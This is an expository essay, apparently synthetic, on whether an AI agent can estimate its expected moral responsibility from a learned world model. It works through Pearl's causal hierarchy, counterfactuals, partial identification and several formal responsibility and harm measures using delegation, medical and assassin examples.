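# Can an AI agent estimate its own expected responsibility from a learned world model?

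## Causal models and the three kinds of causal question

Expected responsibility is how much responsibility for a bad outcome an agent can anticipate from an action before taking it. Some researchers have proposed that artificial agents estimate it and keep it low. Many definitions of responsibility compare what happened with what would have happened in the same case under a different action, so under these definitions the estimate depends on outcomes that never occur. An artificial agent often gets its predictions from a learned world model, which is trained on data to predict what follows from a state and an action. Whether such a model can supply the comparison is a question in causal inference, the study of which conclusions about cause and effect data can support.

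Suppose a software agent wants to estimate its expected responsibility for failure if it delegates a job to a contractor, which is another AI agent (action a), instead of doing the job itself (action b). In trials where a coin flip decided who did each job, the job failed with probability 0.3 under a and 0.2 under b. The 0.3 includes jobs that would also have failed under b. The difference between the two rates, 0.1, measures the risk added by delegating. Neither number generally equals the share of jobs that would fail under a but succeed under b.

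*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) suggests that a natural use for a formal definition of responsibility is to require an AI system to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. A limit on expected responsibility would apply that requirement before any harm occurs. Such a limit matters most where an agent could escape blame for the result of a risky job by passing the job to others. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) accordingly models agents that weigh expected reward against their responsibility for outcomes that several agents jointly cause.

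### A causal model of the delegated job

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and unobserved noise, with a probability distribution over the noise. The delegation case needs two variables besides the noise. A is the action, and F is 1 if the job fails and 0 if it succeeds. The noise, U, stands for everything else that affects the result, such as the state of the files, who holds which permissions, and any randomness in how either agent works.

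Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of job, numbered 1 to 10, and U is the number of the job's kind. Kinds 1 and 2 need a password that only the agent holds. Kind 3 relies on a corrupted file, so no one can complete it. Kind 4 needs a software licence that only the contractor holds. The other six kinds have no such obstacles.

| Kind of job (U) | Probability | If delegated (F_a) | If the agent does it (F_b) |
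|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 | fails | succeeds |
| 3 | 0.1 | fails | fails |
| 4 | 0.1 | succeeds | fails |
| 5 to 10 | 0.6 | succeeds | succeeds |

The equation for F summarizes this table. It sets F = 1 if A = a and U is 1, 2 or 3, or if A = b and U is 3 or 4; otherwise F = 0. Adding up the probabilities gives back the failure rates of 0.3 and 0.2. A second equation, for A, describes how the agent ordinarily chooses, which may depend on the kind of job.

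An intervention overrides the equation for one variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill whose flame someone sets to low by outside means. The meat cooks more slowly, but the gas knob stays where it was, because the change affects only what the flame causes. Likewise, setting A to a makes the agent delegate whatever the kind of job, without changing the kind of job. A randomised trial approximates this by replacing the agent's habits with a coin flip that has no connection to U.

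The potential outcome F_a is the value that F would take in a given case under action a, and F_b is its value in the same case under action b. Every job has both potential outcomes, but an observer sees only one of them. If the agent delegates the job, the observer sees F_a. The joint distribution of F_a and F_b is called the coupling. It gives the probability that each pair of values occurs in the same case, and is listed here in the probability column of the table.

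### Three questions about one job

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, or rungs, which Bareinboim and colleagues link to seeing, doing and imagining.

Rung one concerns what is observed, such as the fraction of delegated jobs in the agent's log that failed. This fraction, P(F = 1 | A = a), depends on how the agent picked the jobs. Suppose it recognises the password jobs, keeps those, and delegates everything else. The contractor then receives kinds 3 to 10 and fails on one in eight, or 12.5 percent, while the agent fails on none of the jobs it keeps. Both failure rates summarise the log accurately, but they are far from the rates in the randomised trial.

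Rung two concerns what happens under an action, such as what fraction of jobs would fail if the agent delegated all of them. This fraction is P(F_a = 1), and the randomised trial gives a value of 0.3.

Rung three concerns what would have happened in the same case under another action. Suppose the agent delegated a job and the job failed. Would it also have failed if the agent had done it itself? This question compares the outcome under a with the outcome under b for the same job. An ordinary trial applies only one action to each job, so it never records both outcomes.

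The answers can support different conclusions. In an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74 percent of the patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32 percent of those who did not. Yet giving the drug to everyone would cut survival to 25 percent, against 40 percent if nobody took it. The drug looked good in the records because doctors had been prescribing it to patients it could help. Only about 2 percent of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug. A family asking whether the lack of treatment was to blame would need this last figure, which Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate only because they had written down the whole model.

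### Calculating a counterfactual

Given a complete structural causal model, a standard method can answer rung-three questions. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, calls its steps abduction, action and prediction. The method applies, for example, to a job that failed after the agent delegated it on the basis of a coin flip.

1. Abduction infers the noise from what happened. All ten kinds were equally likely at the start. Failure under delegation rules out every kind except 1, 2 and 3, which now have probability one third each.
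2. Action replaces the equation for A, setting it to b.
3. Prediction recomputes F for the kinds that remain. The agent would have succeeded on kinds 1 and 2 and failed on kind 3.

The probability that this job would have succeeded in the agent's own hands is therefore two thirds.

The agent's 80 percent success rate answers a rung-two question about jobs in general. Using it as the probability that the agent would have succeeded on this job skips the first step, abduction. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that the procedure answers questions about interventions when the abduction step is empty, and questions about observation when the action step is empty. In the delegation model, 0.8 overestimates the agent's chance of success on this job, because a job the contractor has already failed is more likely than average to involve the corrupted file.

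In Pearl's own, starker example, a player wins a dollar for correctly guessing a fair coin toss and loses a dollar otherwise. Either guess wins half the time, so no experiment will find that the choice of guess affects the average result. Yet a player who has just won can say with certainty that the other guess would have lost. The win reveals how the coin fell, and abduction is the step that uses this information.

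The same distinction arises for learned models of traffic. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) contrasts two ways of predicting what would have happened after a different manoeuvre. Direct prediction uses the alternative action and the history up to the decision. Counterfactual prediction also uses the recording of what actually came next, to infer the state of the world on that occasion and keep other road users' behaviour as it was.

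All this requires both the equations and the distribution of the noise. Pearl stresses that a model lacking either may still give the effects of actions without giving counterfactuals.

### Responsibility before and after the fact

But-for responsibility covers the cases where F occurs under action a and would not have occurred under the alternative b. Before acting, the agent does not know which case it is in, so it averages over the cases it may be in. The result is its expected responsibility in the but-for version:

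P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0)

In the table, this is the probability of kinds 1 and 2, which is 0.2. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) studies the same quantity under the name "probability of necessity and sufficiency". The averaging matches the setup in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), where the agent has a probability distribution over causal models and their noise before it acts.

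A court or an accident investigator starts from the other end, with a failure that has already occurred. The relevant quantity is then the probability of necessity, the probability that F would not have occurred under b, given that a was done and F occurred:

P(F_b = 0 | A = a, F = 1)

This is what the three-step calculation produced, with the answer two thirds. The two quantities have a simple relation when the action is randomised. Start by writing the conditional probability as a ratio:

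P(F_b = 0, A = a, F = 1) / P(A = a, F = 1)

Whenever A = a, the observed F is just F_a, a property that Tian and Pearl call the consistency condition. So F_a can stand in for F:

P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0, A = a) / P(F_a = 1, A = a)

A coin flip is independent of the kind of job, and hence of F_a and F_b taken together. The factor P(A = a) therefore comes out of the top and the bottom and cancels:

probability of necessity = P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0) / P(F_a = 1)

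In the delegation case this is 0.2 divided by 0.3, or two thirds again. Anyone who has the 0.3 from a trial can calculate either quantity from the other, so uncertainty about one means uncertainty about both.

The result requires randomisation. In the earlier example, the agent instead keeps the password jobs and delegates the rest. The delegated jobs fail only when the file is corrupted, and those would have failed anyway, so the probability of necessity is zero. Over all jobs, P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0) is still 0.2, but this comes entirely from the password jobs, which the agent never delegates. An agent that can tell the kinds of job apart should exclude password jobs from its average when it considers delegating one of the others, and its expected responsibility for that job is then also zero.

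### What data can fix and what they cannot

The figures so far rest on a table that the agent in the original case does not have. The agent has only two failure rates, and other models fit those rates just as well. Suppose instead that kinds 1 and 2 have the corrupted files, kind 3 needs the agent's password, and kind 4 succeeds whoever does it. Delegated jobs still fail with probability 0.3, on kinds 1 to 3, and jobs the agent does itself still fail with probability 0.2, on kinds 1 and 2. But only kind 3 now fails because of the delegation, so expected but-for responsibility drops from 0.2 to 0.1, and the probability of necessity from two thirds to one third.

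No trial that assigns jobs by coin flip could distinguish the two models. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that, in general, two models can share a causal graph and behave identically under interventions yet give different counterfactual answers. This difference matters in tort law, where, as Pearl describes it, a defendant owes damages if it is more probable than not that the damage would not have occurred but for the defendant's action. By that standard, the agent would be liable for a delegated failure under the original table but not under the alternative, even though the experimental evidence is identical.

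Statisticians and economists describe this situation in terms of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available type, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it uniquely (Lewbel 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). A randomised trial identifies both failure rates. A quantity is partially identified if the data and assumptions confine it to a range. Lewbel's example is a survey that records only the share of their budgets people spend on food. If the average is, say, 15 percent, the average share for clothing must lie between 0 and 85 percent, and interviewing more people about food will not narrow that range.

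Expected but-for responsibility in the delegation case is partially identified, because the two failure rates are consistent with every value from 0.1 to 0.3. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, present the underlying problem as the fixed margins problem, which is to determine what two separate distributions reveal about their joint distribution. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet studied it in 1951. For potential outcomes, *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) gives the limits on the joint distribution and notes that they are sharp, meaning that no tighter limits follow from the separate distributions alone. The range sometimes narrows to a single value. For example, if the agent never failed at its own jobs, it could have avoided every delegated failure, and its expected responsibility would be exactly 0.3. Such cases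 are exceptions, since Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, some rung-three questions cannot be answered from rung-two information.

Estimation error is a separate problem, and larger samples reduce it. A trial with a hundred delegated jobs will typically miss the true rate of 0.3 by four or five percentage points, and one with ten thousand by about half a point. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, whom Basse and Bojinov quote, distinguished in 1949 between the variability of finite samples and limits that hold "even from an infinite number of observations". An agent with records of ten million randomised jobs could estimate both failure rates almost exactly, but its expected but-for responsibility could still be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3.

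## Which measures of responsibility need counterfactuals

How much this gap matters depends on the measure of responsibility the agent uses. Some proposed measures need only the failure rates, while others need the coupling of F_a and F_b or even more detail.

### Blameworthiness as a difference between two probabilities

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from how much more likely the bad outcome is under the action than under an alternative. Leaving costs aside, the blameworthiness of a relative to b is

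max(0, P(F_a = 1) − P(F_b = 1))

If there are several alternatives, the measure uses the one that gives the highest figure. Interventional blameworthiness is a convenient name for this quantity because both probabilities describe what happens under an action. It is therefore a rung-two measure, and a randomised trial is enough to estimate it. For delegating a job, it is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

The formula uses nothing else from the agent's causal models. The original and alternative tables of job kinds differ on which failures the agent could have avoided, yet both give 0.1.

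Cost complicates this. In one of their examples, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore multiply the difference by a factor that shrinks when the alternative is expensive:

(N − max(0, c(b) − c(a))) / N

Here c(a) and c(b) are the expected costs of the two actions, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less cost matters.

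The definition of c again requires rung three, counterfactuals, because it combines two courses of action in a single case. Certain variables record an action's burdens, such as effort or danger. The cost of b is the average loss of utility if those variables took the values they would have under b while everything else stayed as it ordinarily is.

Suppose the agent ordinarily delegates, and that doing every job itself would mean overtime on 20 percent of them. Overtime costs the agent's owner 1 unit if the job succeeds and 3 units if it fails, because the owner then needs the same hours for repairs. To calculate c(b), the agent must know how often overtime under b coincides with failure under a. The cost is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 if the contractor would fail all the overtime jobs, and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if the contractor would complete them all. An ordinary trial cannot distinguish these cases. With N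 set to 1 and no cost for delegating, the blameworthiness of delegating is 0.04 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

The problem disappears if overtime costs the same whether or not the job succeeds. More generally, the pairing is unnecessary when utility is the sum of a cost part and an outcome part, and the cost variables do not influence the other variables. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) treats the expected cost of each action as a given number. With that simplification, the whole measure is on rung two.

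Intention has the same structure as cost. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the outcome been the same anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the expected utility of an action a with that of an alternative b, where b is evaluated with the chosen outcome variables fixed at the values they would have had under a. The agent intends to affect those variables if fixing them makes b at least as good as a, and fixing a smaller set would not.

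In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus. He gains 100 units if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he goes to jail. Suppose the bomb kills Rufus with probability 0.9 and puts Louis in jail with probability 0.2. Planting it is worth 90 − 40, or 50. Not planting it would be worth 90 if Rufus's fate were the same as if he had. Louis would then prefer not to plant it, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. Because the two utilities add, the calculation needs only the two separate probabilities, which trials of bombs could in principle supply. If the value of one outcome depended on the other, Louis would in general need to know the joint probability of Rufus's fate if he plants the bomb and his own fate if he doesn't, which is a rung-three question.

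Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that full moral responsibility also requires that the action caused the outcome, which is a judgement about what happened. They expect an autonomous agent that applies their definitions to concentrate on the forward-looking parts, especially blameworthiness. An agent that concentrates on those parts and has a simple enough account of costs does not need counterfactuals.

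A measure with "counterfactual" in its name does not necessarily need counterfactuals. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses "counterfactual responsibility" to mean that an agent had, at some point on the way to an outcome, a strategy to prevent it. A strategy that is sure to prevent failure has a failure probability of zero, which is a rung-two fact. When such a strategy exists, every failure was avoidable, so the counterfactual follows from that fact. In the delegation case, the agent has no such strategy if chance counts as another player, because it fails at a fifth of its own jobs.

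### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Interventional blameworthiness is easy to estimate, but it is the same for some very different actions. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover unaided, so its recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 percent. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent of patients and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction.

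Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, but treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived. In the example, the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered without treatment, so half of the allergic patients, or 10 percent of all patients, would have survived untreated. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors would favour treatment 1 for this reason. Interventional blameworthiness is zero for both treatments because they lower the death rate equally, from 50 to 20 percent.

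To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues compare what a person gets under the action with what the same person would have got under a default action. They count only the cases where the person ends up worse off. If b is the default and U_a and U_b are the person's utility under each action, the expected harm of a is

E[max(0, U_b − U_a)]

where E stands for the average over cases. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, this equals P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0), the same quantity as expected but-for responsibility. In that setting interventional blameworthiness is max(0, E[U_b − U_a]). The formulas differ only in whether one averages before or after discarding the negative values, and this moves the measure from rung two to rung three. Averaging first lets the patients whom a treatment saves make up for the patients whom it kills.

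Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. For treatment 1 this is 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1. A trial measures the difference of 0.3 but not how it splits. The same goes for delegation, where the extra failure rate of 0.1 is a harm of 0.2 less a benefit of 0.1 under the original table, and a harm of 0.1 with no benefit under the alternative. (Given the two failure rates, interventional blameworthiness is in fact the lowest value that but-for responsibility can take.)

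But a trial of the two treatments would not reveal which one was harmful. The figures of 0 and 10 percent come from the causal model that Richens and colleagues wrote for their example. In a trial, 50 percent of untreated patients would die, compared with 20 percent of those given either treatment. With those death rates, each treatment could harm anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of patients. The allergy might affect only patients who would have died anyway, or only patients who would have lived. A doctor who prefers treatment 1 is relying on knowledge of how the treatments work.

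Richens and colleagues also prove a more general result about what they call factual objectives, which score only the circumstances, the action and the outcome, and so use no counterfactuals. Suppose the user's utility depends sufficiently on outcomes, and the agent has at least two options besides the default. Then for any factual objective, there is some change in the environment after which an agent pursuing it may do needless harm, meaning that it picks an action even though another is less harmful and at least as good for the user on average. This holds even if the agent retrains after the change.

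The proof constructs two environments in which every action has exactly the same outcome probabilities. Two actions are equally useful, but the one that is more harmful in the first environment is less harmful in the second. A factual objective gives each action the same score in both environments, so it must fail to prefer the less harmful action in at least one. An agent that wants to minimise harm but has learned only outcome probabilities cannot reliably choose the less harmful action either, because it cannot tell which environment it is in. The theorem shows that such an agent needs more information, but does not supply it. For their main results, Richens and colleagues assume that the structural causal model is known.

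Expected harm also depends on the default action. If the default is to do nothing, a passer-by with no duty to treat a patient does no harm by walking on. If guidelines require treatment 1, a doctor who withholds it causes an expected harm of 0.3, because 30 percent of patients would die without it but survive with it. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is asking the question. That choice is normative, so causal knowledge alone can't determine it.

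### Averaging a degree of responsibility

But-for responsibility is all or nothing in each case, which gives odd results when many people contribute. If a candidate wins by eleven votes to none, no single voter could have changed the result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), give each voter partial responsibility instead. An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

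1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. An action that is not a cause at all gets zero. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and the degree is 1.

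The degree of responsibility describes a single, fully known case. For an agent that is unsure which case it is in, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over the cases the agent considers possible before acting. In one of their examples, all ten marksmen in a firing squad shoot, but only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If nobody knows who has the live bullet, each marksman has blame 1/10.

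Their longer example concerns Suzy, who is about to throw a rock at a bottle and does not know what Billy is doing. She thinks four situations equally likely:

- Billy has already broken the bottle. Her throw causes nothing, so her degree of responsibility is 0.
- Billy throws extra hard, and both rocks hit at the same moment. The bottle's fate would depend on Suzy only if Billy did not throw. That is one change, so her degree is 1/2.
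- Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's arrives too late. Keep fixed the fact that Billy's rock does not hit the bottle, and the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw. This needs no changes, so her degree is 1.
- Billy does not throw. Her degree is again 1.

The average is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 5/8. The figure for the third situation is disputable, because it involves imagining that Billy throws accurately, nothing is in the way, and his rock still does not hit. Chockler and Halpern also describe a version of the definition that rules out such unreasonable combinations. Under that version, Suzy's degree of responsibility in the third situation is 1/2, and her blame falls to 1/2 as well. Her interventional blameworthiness is much lower, at 1/4, because the bottle is certain to end up broken if she throws and has a 3/4 chance of ending up broken if she does not.

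An average over cases is not, in general, easier to learn than the cases themselves. In the delegation model, the only variables besides the noise are the action and the result, so there is nothing else to change. The degree of responsibility for delegating is therefore 1 if the job fails under a and succeeds under b, and 0 otherwise. Its average over cases is expected but-for responsibility, which no trial of the two actions can determine.

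Unrecorded variables add further uncertainty. If an observer records only who throws and whether the bottle breaks, Suzy's second and third situations look identical, since the bottle breaks with or without her. Her blame could be anywhere from 1/2 to 3/4, depending on how the two situations' combined probability of 1/2 is divided between them. Recording which rock hits would help, but would not solve the coupling problem.

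*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) presents a recent graded score for probabilistic structural causal models, which it calls a "model-relative responsibility measure". Chockler and Halpern's blame is also model-relative, because people with different models can calculate different values from the same data.

### The probability of causing the outcome

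*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and Van Hees, 2012) builds its account on the idea that an agent is responsible only if one could reasonably demand that it had acted otherwise. Beckers translates this idea into causal models. On his reading, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and it believed that some other action was less likely to cause it.

For causation, Braham and Van Hees use the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same instant and either bullet would have been fatal. Neither assassin could have saved the victim by holding fire, so neither has but-for responsibility. But each shot was sufficient by itself, so under the NESS test both assassins caused the death.

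In the delegation model, delegating is a NESS cause of a failure exactly when the job fails under a and would have succeeded under b. The probability that delegating causes a failure is therefore again P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0), which is 0.2 under the original table and 0.1 under the alternative. The probability that keeping the job causes a failure is P(F_b = 1, F_a = 0), which is 0.1 under the original table and 0 under the alternative.

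Delegating is ahead by 0.1 under both tables because jobs that fail under both actions add equally to the two failure rates, so they cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. The difference between the failure rates therefore equals the difference between the two probabilities of causing a failure. An agent can work out from failure rates alone which action is more likely to cause a failure, but not how likely either action is to cause one.

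The shortcut relies on a model with no variables except the action, the outcome and noise. Beckers gives an example with more variables, in which the action less likely to cause the outcome makes the outcome more likely. A bomb has three detonators and two switches. Detonator 1 works if only switch 1 is on, detonator 2 works if only switch 2 is on, and detonator 3 works whenever switch 1 is on. One assassin controls switch 1 and a second controls switch 2. The second believes the first will turn on switch 1 with probability 0.6.

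| Switch 2 | Switch 1 | Detonators that work | Does the setting of switch 2 cause an explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On (0.6) | 3 | No |
| On | Off (0.4) | 2 | Yes |
| Off | On (0.6) | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| Off | Off (0.4) | None | No explosion |

In the third row, surprisingly, leaving switch 2 off is a cause of the explosion under all three definitions of causation that Beckers checks. Detonator 1 works only because switch 2 is off, so leaving the switch off helps to set off the bomb, although detonator 3 would have set it off anyway.

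The second assassin turns on switch 2, which raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. But the probability that his choice causes the explosion is 0.4, compared with 0.6 if he had left the switch off. Under Braham and Van Hees's condition, he is not responsible because he chose the action least likely to cause the outcome. Beckers finds this unacceptable because the assassin knowingly made the explosion certain.

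Beckers therefore ranks the probability of the outcome above the probability of causing it. In his definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and some alternative either would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but been less likely to cause it. He uses his own refinement of the NESS test to decide what counts as causing.

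Under this ranking, comparing actions rarely requires rung three. In the delegation case, the failure rates of 0.3 and 0.2 are enough to show that the alternative is better. The probability of causing the failure matters only when two actions have exactly the same failure rate. Measured rates are seldom exactly equal, but the rates will be equal when the outcome is certain whatever the agent does. Beckers gives the example of a highly trained firing squad in which each member expects all the others to shoot. One member holding fire would not change the prisoner's chances, so nobody would be responsible under a test based only on the probability of the outcome. Under Beckers's definition, each member is responsible because shooting is more likely to cause the death than not shooting. Rung three is therefore needed mostly in cases where an agent could plead that someone else would have done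 the same thing.

The definition compares actions, but it also requires that the action caused the outcome. This matters when an agent wants to forecast how often it will be responsible. If it keeps the job, it will never be responsible, because no available action has a lower failure rate. If it delegates, it will be responsible with probability P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0), which the failure rates don't determine. An agent that wants to avoid responsibility altogether can mostly follow the failure rates, but one that accepts a small amount of expected responsibility needs the coupling to know whether it has stayed within its limit.

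Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility for agents who are responsible. It is the increase in the probability of the outcome plus a weight α times the increase in the probability of causing it, ignoring the second term if it is negative. For the second assassin, the degree is 0.4. For an agent whose delegation causes a job to fail, it is 0.1 + 0.1α under both tables, because of the cancellation described above. A trial can therefore determine how responsible the agent is when it is responsible, but not how often it is responsible.

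### Pre-emption and overdetermination

Even an agent that knew the coupling of F_a and F_b could not calculate all of these measures. In Beckers's second version of the two assassins example, the first assassin is slightly faster. The first bullet kills the victim, who collapses and so avoids the second. This is pre-emption, where one cause produces an outcome before another that would have produced it too. If either assassin alone had held fire, the victim would still have died. Both assassins therefore have the same pair of potential outcomes, even though only the first caused the death.

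The assassins differ in the path from shot to death. If we hold fixed the fact that the second bullet missed and remove the first shot, the victim survives. This uses a third potential outcome, the result when the first assassin holds fire and the second bullet still misses. The model can represent this outcome only if it includes the second bullet's path as a variable, and a trial that records only shots and deaths provides no data on that path.

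Richens and colleagues deal with pre-emption by measuring harm only along chosen causal paths. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the total harm of Alice's theft is zero. If the path through Eve's decision is blocked, Eve does not steal the clubs in the imagined alternative, and the harm of Alice's theft is their full value.

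An agent that knows every equation must still choose which causal paths to include. Richens and colleagues discuss two stories with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, so Alice shoots him and he dies painlessly. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story, but many would deny that she harmed him in the second. Richens and colleagues match these judgements by counting only the direct path in the first story and all paths in the second.

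Researchers also disagree about what to keep fixed when defining causation. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's rival definition of harm requires the action to be an actual cause of a bad outcome. Richens and colleagues object with the case of an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and another shoots him because there is none, so he would have died whatever the officer did. But if one keeps fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have worked, and the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Because researchers disagree about such cases, "the probability of causing the outcome" can mean several different quantities even within one model.

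An outcome is overdetermined when several causes are present and each is enough to produce it. For example, when two assassins fire simultaneously, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Interventional blameworthiness can vanish in these cases. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman is nearly sure that at least ten others will overfish, so he has almost no blameworthiness for joining in. To avoid this result, Friedenberg and Halpern compare the probability of the outcome with what it would be if the group coordinated, allowing for the cost of coordination, and then divide the blame among the members. This method still compares probabilities under different actions, so it handles overdetermination at rung two, but it needs an estimate of what coordination would achieve.

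The table below lists the rung each measure needs and the measure's value for delegating a job under the original and alternative tables of job kinds.

| Measure | What the agent has to know | Rung | Original / alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strategy to prevent F (*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*) | Whether some strategy makes the probability of F zero | Two | None / none |
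| Interventional blameworthiness (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | max(0, P(F_a = 1) − P(F_b = 1)) | Two | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Cost and intention (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | Expected utility with some variables as under one action and the rest as under another | Three in general; two if utilities add up and the variables do not interact | Depends on the utilities |
| Expected harm, with b as default (Richens and colleagues) | E[max(0, U_b − U_a)] | Three | 0.2 / 0.1 |
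| Degree of blame (Chockler and Halpern) | Average of 1/(k + 1), counting zero where a is not a cause | Three | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Probability of causing F (Braham and Van Hees) | P(a causes F) | Three | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Whether an alternative was better (Beckers) | The failure rates, then the probabilities of causing F if the rates are equal | Two, or three in a tie | Yes / yes |

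## What the causal hierarchy theorem proves

The original and alternative tables of job kinds give the same failure rates, but expected but-for responsibility is 0.2 under the original and 0.1 under the alternative. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that this kind of disagreement is normal and not limited to small invented examples. For almost every structural causal model, there is another model that matches it in every observation and experiment but differs on some counterfactual.

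Before the theorem was proved, Pearl wrote in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that questions on one rung require information from that rung or a higher one. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" expresses the same idea. The theorem makes precise how often information from a lower rung fails to determine answers on a higher one. It is less informative about which questions are affected, and an agent with a particular measure of responsibility needs to know whether questions about that measure are among them.

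### Agreement and collapse

Two models agree on rung two if they give the same probability to every result of every experiment, including experiments that set several variables at once. Passive observation counts as an experiment that sets nothing, so models that agree on rung two also agree on rung one. To agree on rung three, they must also give the same joint probabilities for outcomes under different actions in the same case.

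Suppose M is the true model. Rung three collapses to rung two at M if every model that agrees with M on rung two also agrees with it on rung three. An investigator could then run the experiments, write down any model that fits the results, and read off the right answer to every counterfactual question, even if the model's equations were wrong. If rung three does not collapse, at least one counterfactual question has more than one answer that fits the experimental results.

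In words, the theorem is that for almost every structural causal model, no rung collapses to a lower one. The formal version has to define "almost every". Bareinboim and colleagues count models that agree on rung three as one model, and describe each by a list of K probabilities, which is a point in K-dimensional space. The theorem then reads:

The set of points at which any rung collapses to a lower one has Lebesgue measure zero.

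Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A line drawn across a square has measure zero because it has no area, although it contains infinitely many points. Likewise, models that collapse exist, but a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. The theorem covers models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, in which no variable indirectly causes itself.

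The delegation case is small enough to check by counting. Each job has three relevant features, each with two possible values: what the agent would ordinarily do with it, F_a and F_b. That makes eight combinations, whose probabilities add up to 1, so seven can vary freely. The agent's log shows how often each of the four pairs of action and result occurs. Those frequencies also add up to 1, so the log supplies three numbers. A randomised trial adds the two failure rates. No observation or experiment supplies the remaining two numbers, which describe how F_a and F_b pair up, one among the jobs the agent would ordinarily delegate and the other among those it would ordinarily keep.

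The data determine the pairing within a group only if one of the actions always or never fails there, or if the group is empty. Each condition sets some probabilities to zero, which places the model on the boundary of the seven-dimensional region. The boundary has no volume, so the set of models where collapse occurs has measure zero.

The result is even stronger for rungs one and two. Bareinboim and colleagues show that rung two does not collapse to rung one for any model. If a log shows that delegated jobs fail more often, there is always a model that fits the log in which hidden factors determine both the agent's choice and the result, and the choice has no effect. A trial can rule this model out. The step from rung two to rung three is harder because more trials of the same kind can't help.

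### A patient who took a treatment and died

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate that step with two models of a medical treatment. Both models use two independent fair coins, U₁ and U₂, as noise, and in both the patient takes the treatment if U₁ = 1.

In the no-effect model, the patient lives if U₂ = 1 and dies if U₂ = 0, with or without treatment. In the opposite-effects model, treated patients live if U₂ = 1, but untreated patients live if U₂ = 0. Treatment would therefore save half of all patients and kill the other half. Each row of the table has probability 1/4.

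| U₁ | U₂ | Treated? | No-effect model: if untreated | No-effect model: if treated | Opposite-effects model: if untreated | Opposite-effects model: if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | dies | dies | lives | dies |
| 0 | 1 | No | lives | lives | dies | lives |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | dies | dies | lives | dies |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | lives | lives | dies | lives |

Hospital records would look the same under both models. A quarter of patients take the treatment and live, a quarter take it and die, and the untreated half splits the same way. Experiments would look the same too, since half the patients would live whether doctors treated everyone or no one.

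A patient who took the treatment and died is in the third row in both models, with U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0. The probability that this patient would have lived untreated is 0 under the no-effect model and 1 under the opposite-effects model.

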